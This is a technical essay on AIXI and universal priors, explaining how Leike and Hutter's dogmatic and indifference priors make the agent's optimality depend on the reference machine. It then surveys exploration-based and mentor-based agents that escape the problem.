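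They turn this idea into a theorem about any rival predictor. The total log loss of Solomonoff induction exceeds the rival's by at most a constant, which depends only on the agreed machine, plus the information that the rival's code contains about the data beyond what is already on the tape. They also prove that no short procedure, even a randomized one, will on average produce code with much of this extra information. We can't be sure that Solomonoff induction will predict well, but we have no realistic way to find a method with a much lower total loss.

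That is a reason to use Solomonoff induction even without an objective prior, but not a reason to prefer an ordinary machine to the one with Ashley's whole history and an invasion built in. The rigged machine can run the ordinary machine's programs after a 20-bit prefix, so the same guarantee holds for it with a constant at most 20 bits larger. The theorem also applies only to log loss, which lets a predictor hedge between outcomes. If a predictor has to choose 0 or 1 each time, Solomonoff induction gets every bit wrong on some sequence, while one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues call this an important limitation because many real situations require choosing a specific action.

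## Why the bounded cost does not protect AIXI

An agent, unlike a predictor, influences the data it receives. Ashley raises this at the end of the Arbital dialogue by asking whether an agent that used Solomonoff induction could predict that dropping an anvil on its own head would end its observations. Yudkowsky then promises, in his own name, that the two speakers will go on to discuss AIXI "once that section is up, which it currently isn't". AIXI is an agent that uses Solomonoff induction for its beliefs and picks actions by expected reward.

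In July 2015, Leike and Hutter (2015) presented *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* at a conference in Paris. The paper proves that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI behave badly and never recover. The dialogue came five months later but doesn't mention this result.

### What AIXI maximises

Marcus Hutter defined AIXI in 2000. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given the history so far and the latest action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history.

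The value of a policy in an environment is the reward it can expect there, with later rewards counting for less. This discounting keeps the total finite. In a common version, each reward counts for a fixed fraction γ of the one before, and

value = (1 − γ) × the expected total of r1 + γ × r2 + γ² × r3 + …

The factor 1 − γ puts every value on a scale from 0 to 1, where a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

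AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it uses a universal mixture of all the computable ones, written ξ. It updates the mixture's weights by Bayes's rule and follows the policy with the highest value under ξ. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that AIXI therefore gets the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. This guarantee follows almost directly from the definition, since AIXI plans with the same weights that are used in the average. The guarantee doesn't ensure a good result in the environment AIXI is in, or a good average under weights from another machine.

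### The dogmatic prior

Take any computable policy π that we would like AIXI to follow, however foolish. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ while the agent follows π. As soon as the agent takes an action that π would not have taken, ν pays a reward of 0, and it goes on paying 0 forever. They call this "hell". The dogmatic prior combines the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

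where ε is a small positive number. This is still a universal mixture, because every computable environment had a positive weight in ξ and multiplying by ε/2 keeps it positive.

If ε is 0.1, the weights on ν and ξ are 0.5 and 0.05. (Weights in this theory may add up to less than 1, and only their ratio matters here.) So ν has 1/1.1 of the total weight, or about 91 per cent. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes's rule leaves their shares unchanged. Suppose π has an expected value of 1/3.

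| | Under ν | Under ξ | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the weight | 0.91 | 0.09 | |
| Value of following π | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Value of deviating | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.09 |

AIXI therefore follows π, and continues to do so as long as π's expected value under ξ is above 0.1, even if some other policy would earn a reward of 1 at every step.

In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent predicts bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess. A policy π that gets every third bit right earns 1/3 on average, so a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI at that level, although random guessing would get half the bits right. If the bits are all zeros, π could guess 1, 1, 0 over and over. AIXI would soon be almost certain that its next guess of 1 would be wrong, but would make it anyway because it expects to lose all future reward if it guesses 0 when π would guess 1.

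Similarly, an agent choosing between slot machines could stay on any one of them that pays out something on average.

### Why the evidence never arrives

ν starts ahead of ξ by a factor of 10, or 3.3 bits. The blind program would have lost a lead that size within an item or two. Here the lead lasts indefinitely because the two hypotheses differ only in their predictions of what would happen if the agent deviated from π, and the agent doesn't deviate.

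The bound on prediction error still holds. On any history that π produces, ξ′ makes the same predictions as ξ, so the dogmatic prior adds no log loss once we rescale the weights. But no such bound applies to the lost reward. An agent that earns 1/3 per step where it could have earned 1 loses another 2/3 at every step.

Young reconciles AIXI's arbitrarily poor decisions with the guarantees for Solomonoff induction by pointing out that the error bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large. That is true, but even a bound of 3.3 bits, which would satisfy any reasonable demand on a predictor, does not protect this agent, so the size of the bound is not the problem.

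Punishing AIXI might not make it abandon a bad policy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* imagines a version that only outputs "I am stupid". If we gave it no reward for long enough, its expected reward for this would fall below ε, and it would then risk trying something else. But if ε is tiny, the punishment has to be extremely consistent, and an occasional accidental reward, from a cosmic ray for example, could be enough to keep the agent repeating the same output.

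Ashley objected that a suitable machine can justify any prediction. Leike and Hutter prove the equivalent for actions. For any computable policy, some universal mixture makes AIXI's value almost equal to that policy's in every environment. To prove this, they make ε so small that AIXI copies the policy for the first k steps, whatever happens, and choose k large enough that discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. If the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, the policy doesn't have to be computable, because only a finite list of its actions matters.

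It is also hard to avoid this construction by restricting the class of environments. The proof above requires ξ to belong to that class, but Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), removes this requirement by giving each environment a copy that differs only in sending the agent to hell if it deviates, and by putting much more weight on the copy than on the original.

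### A dogmatic machine can be close to an ordinary one

Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the lengths of the translations between an ordinary machine and the dogmatic one, and these translations can be very short. This weakens Blaine's defence that rigged machines would be visibly absurd.

Suppose ε is 1/1024. According to their table, the dogmatic machine needs 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The weight of ε/2 on ξ would suggest 11, but the one-bit difference hardly matters. To run the dogmatic machine's programs, the ordinary machine needs a description of itself, of π and of ε, plus a constant that the table doesn't specify. If π is "always do nothing", the descriptions of π and ε are both short.

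A few extra bits can also make a dogmatic machine keep AIXI following π at much lower expected values. Each extra bit halves ε, so at about 30 bits AIXI would follow π until π's expected value fell below a billionth of the maximum.

Leike and Hutter say that we should consider such machines unnatural. They do not say how absurd the dogmatic machine would look, but their figures suggest that it need not look absurd. A prefix of 10 bits is far shorter than the hundreds of bits Kolmogorov allowed for, and unlike the obstinate machine, a dogmatic one need not make the program for any better hypothesis much longer. Someone who read the machine's specification would probably notice the clause about hell, but a test of complexity could easily miss it.

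This doesn't show that AIXI would behave dogmatically on an ordinary machine. Several commenters on the LessWrong post suspect that the problem would arise only in a language designed to create it, and that picking C++ would avoid it. Nobody has proved this, as one of them admits.

### Scores that depend on the machine

Leike and Hutter's other bad prior, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose the agent has two buttons, and a hidden coin toss before each step determines whether they are swapped. Whichever button the agent presses, it is equally likely to get either button's effect. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine that works like this, using the first m bits of every program as the coin tosses. All policies then have the same value, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This machine is easier to dismiss, since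 it has no programs of m bits or fewer and has to be redesigned if the agent's lifetime increases.

Bad priors also affect the measurement of intelligence. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed scoring a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal mixture. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same mixture as the measure. If the mixtures differ, that guarantee no longer holds, and an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score as close as we like to the minimum on an ordinary version of the measure.

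We can also keep AIXI unchanged and choose an intelligence measure on which it scores badly. Whatever AIXI's first action is, we can define an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other. If this environment has 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. With a suitable mixture, even the policy "do nothing" scores close to the maximum.

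AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever machine it uses, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved this in 2002, but Leike and Hutter show that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. Suppose some policy does better than a policy π in one environment. The two must then act differently after some history. We can define an environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as π does and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than π there, so it doesn't do at least as well as π in every environment. This argument works for any π, including one that always takes the same action.

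Leike and Hutter conclude that any nontrivial optimality result that remains for AIXI depends on the choice of machine, and that AIXI is therefore a relative theory of intelligence.

### Where AIXI still does well

Under any universal mixture, if the environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability 1. The agent stuck at one third correct will therefore learn that it is going to earn about 1/3, but it may never learn what it would have earned by acting differently.

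An agent that cares only about the next reward can escape in the prediction task. When it expects a guess to be wrong, that guess has a value close to zero, so the agent loses almost nothing by trying the other bit. Leike and Hutter remark that no threat of hell can deter such a hedonistic agent. But this escape seems to depend on the bits being predictable. If they come from a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.7, always guessing 0 still earns 0.3 per step on average. With ε at 0.1, guessing 1 has an expected reward of only about 0.06 under the dogmatic prior, so even this agent would keep guessing 0.

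An agent that plans as AIXI does also eventually acts optimally if its prior covers only ergodic Markov decision processes and it looks further and further ahead as it gets older. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and the action, and in an ergodic one the agent can always get back to the states it has left. This class contains no hell, since hell is a state that the agent can never leave, so a dogmatic prior is impossible. But assuming that no mistake is permanent is much stronger than assuming computability.

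### Exploration and its dangers

The problem arises because AIXI explores only when its prior makes exploration look worthwhile. Laurent Orseau's 2010 paper *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* had already proved that AIXI can be suboptimal, and traced the difficulty to the agent being active, whereas a sequence predictor is passive. Choosing a better machine could not remove the problem altogether. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, and therefore no version of AIXI on any machine, can guarantee that it will eventually stay within a margin of less than 1/4 of the best achievable value in every computable environment.

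More recent work has not changed this for AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues, repeats that some universal priors prevent AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says more generally that objective guarantees are hard to prove for agents designed to succeed in so many environments. The positive results are for agents that explore more than AIXI does.

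One such agent is Lattimore's BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added periods of exploration. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine is used.

Thompson sampling is another method, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Under the dogmatic prior with ε at 0.1, about one draw in eleven comes from the ordinary part of the mixture, and the best policy for that environment may well depart from π. The first reward above zero after a departure refutes ν for good. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use this method for several agents playing a game whose rules they do not know. Each agent becomes almost certain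 to be playing close to its best response to the others, even if it did not know at first that they existed.

Kim and Lee obtain a similar guarantee by simpler means. Their agent, AIQI, predicts how much reward will follow each action, without modeling its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but takes a random action a fixed fraction of the time. With suitable settings, its performance eventually stays as close to the best achievable value as we like. The guarantee requires AIQI's prior to give some weight to the true pattern of its future rewards, but the amount of weight doesn't matter in the long run.

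All these guarantees are about the long run, and an agent may not survive that long. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a 2021 proof that an agent certain to become optimal in every environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including any that destroy it. The standard of success is also too lenient, because it compares the agent with the best it can still do from its current position. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can meet this standard by walking into a trap where rewards are low and its actions make no difference. They add that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

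A commenter on *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* gives a case in which no fixed rate of exploration could be right. Two theories of physics fit everything observed so far, and an experiment could distinguish them, but it would destroy the universe if the first theory were true. Whether to run it depends on how probable the first theory is, which depends on the prior.

### Teaching the agent

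Cole Wyeth, who worked on the Thompson sampling result, defends AIXI in the LessWrong post *responses to all criticisms of aixi*. He regards the choice of machine as a way of encoding knowledge, and AIXI's refusal to explore when the risk looks too great as a "feature not a bug". This is a fair defence of how AIXI uses its prior, but someone still has to supply the right knowledge. If the prior wrongly predicts that an action leads to hell, the agent will avoid that action and never discover the mistake.

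Wyeth proposes correcting the agent's misconceptions by giving it a suitable history of actions and results. A commenter on the earlier LessWrong post had suggested a similar "pure learning" phase, in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and forces it to try various actions. This would work well against the simple dogmatic prior, since one forced deviation followed by a reward above zero eliminates ν.

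Another commenter asked how the operator would know when to stop training. The prior might give a large weight to an environment just like our universe, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No training phase could safely test that. A hell that punishes deviations only after step T would cause the same problem that the switching machine caused for prediction, because training that ended before T would not reduce the hell's weight. The commenter concluded that an agent with a good prior doesn't need forced exploration, and that forced exploration may not be enough for an agent with a bad prior.

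Ebtekar and Cohen keep the teacher available permanently. Their agent hands control to a trusted mentor at random moments, which become rarer over time, and whenever its own expected reward falls too low. They prove that it learns to do about as well as its best mentor. The choice of prior affects their bound through the logarithm of the weight on the true environment, so changing the machine adds a term proportional to the translation constant. That term grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average effect per step goes to zero. This is close to an invariance theorem for an agent, but it compares the agent only with its mentors, not with the best possible policy.

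The design also deliberately gives the agent something like a fear of hell. The agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is a large number, although real rewards stay between 0 and 1. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it has, by its own estimate, little to gain from a new action and a great deal to lose, so it leaves new actions to the mentor. If L is large enough, the agent never causes a given kind of catastrophe before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each additional bit in the shortest program that recognises the catastrophe. If that program is 100 bits longer on one machine than on another, and nothing else changes, L must be about 10^30 times as large on the first machine.
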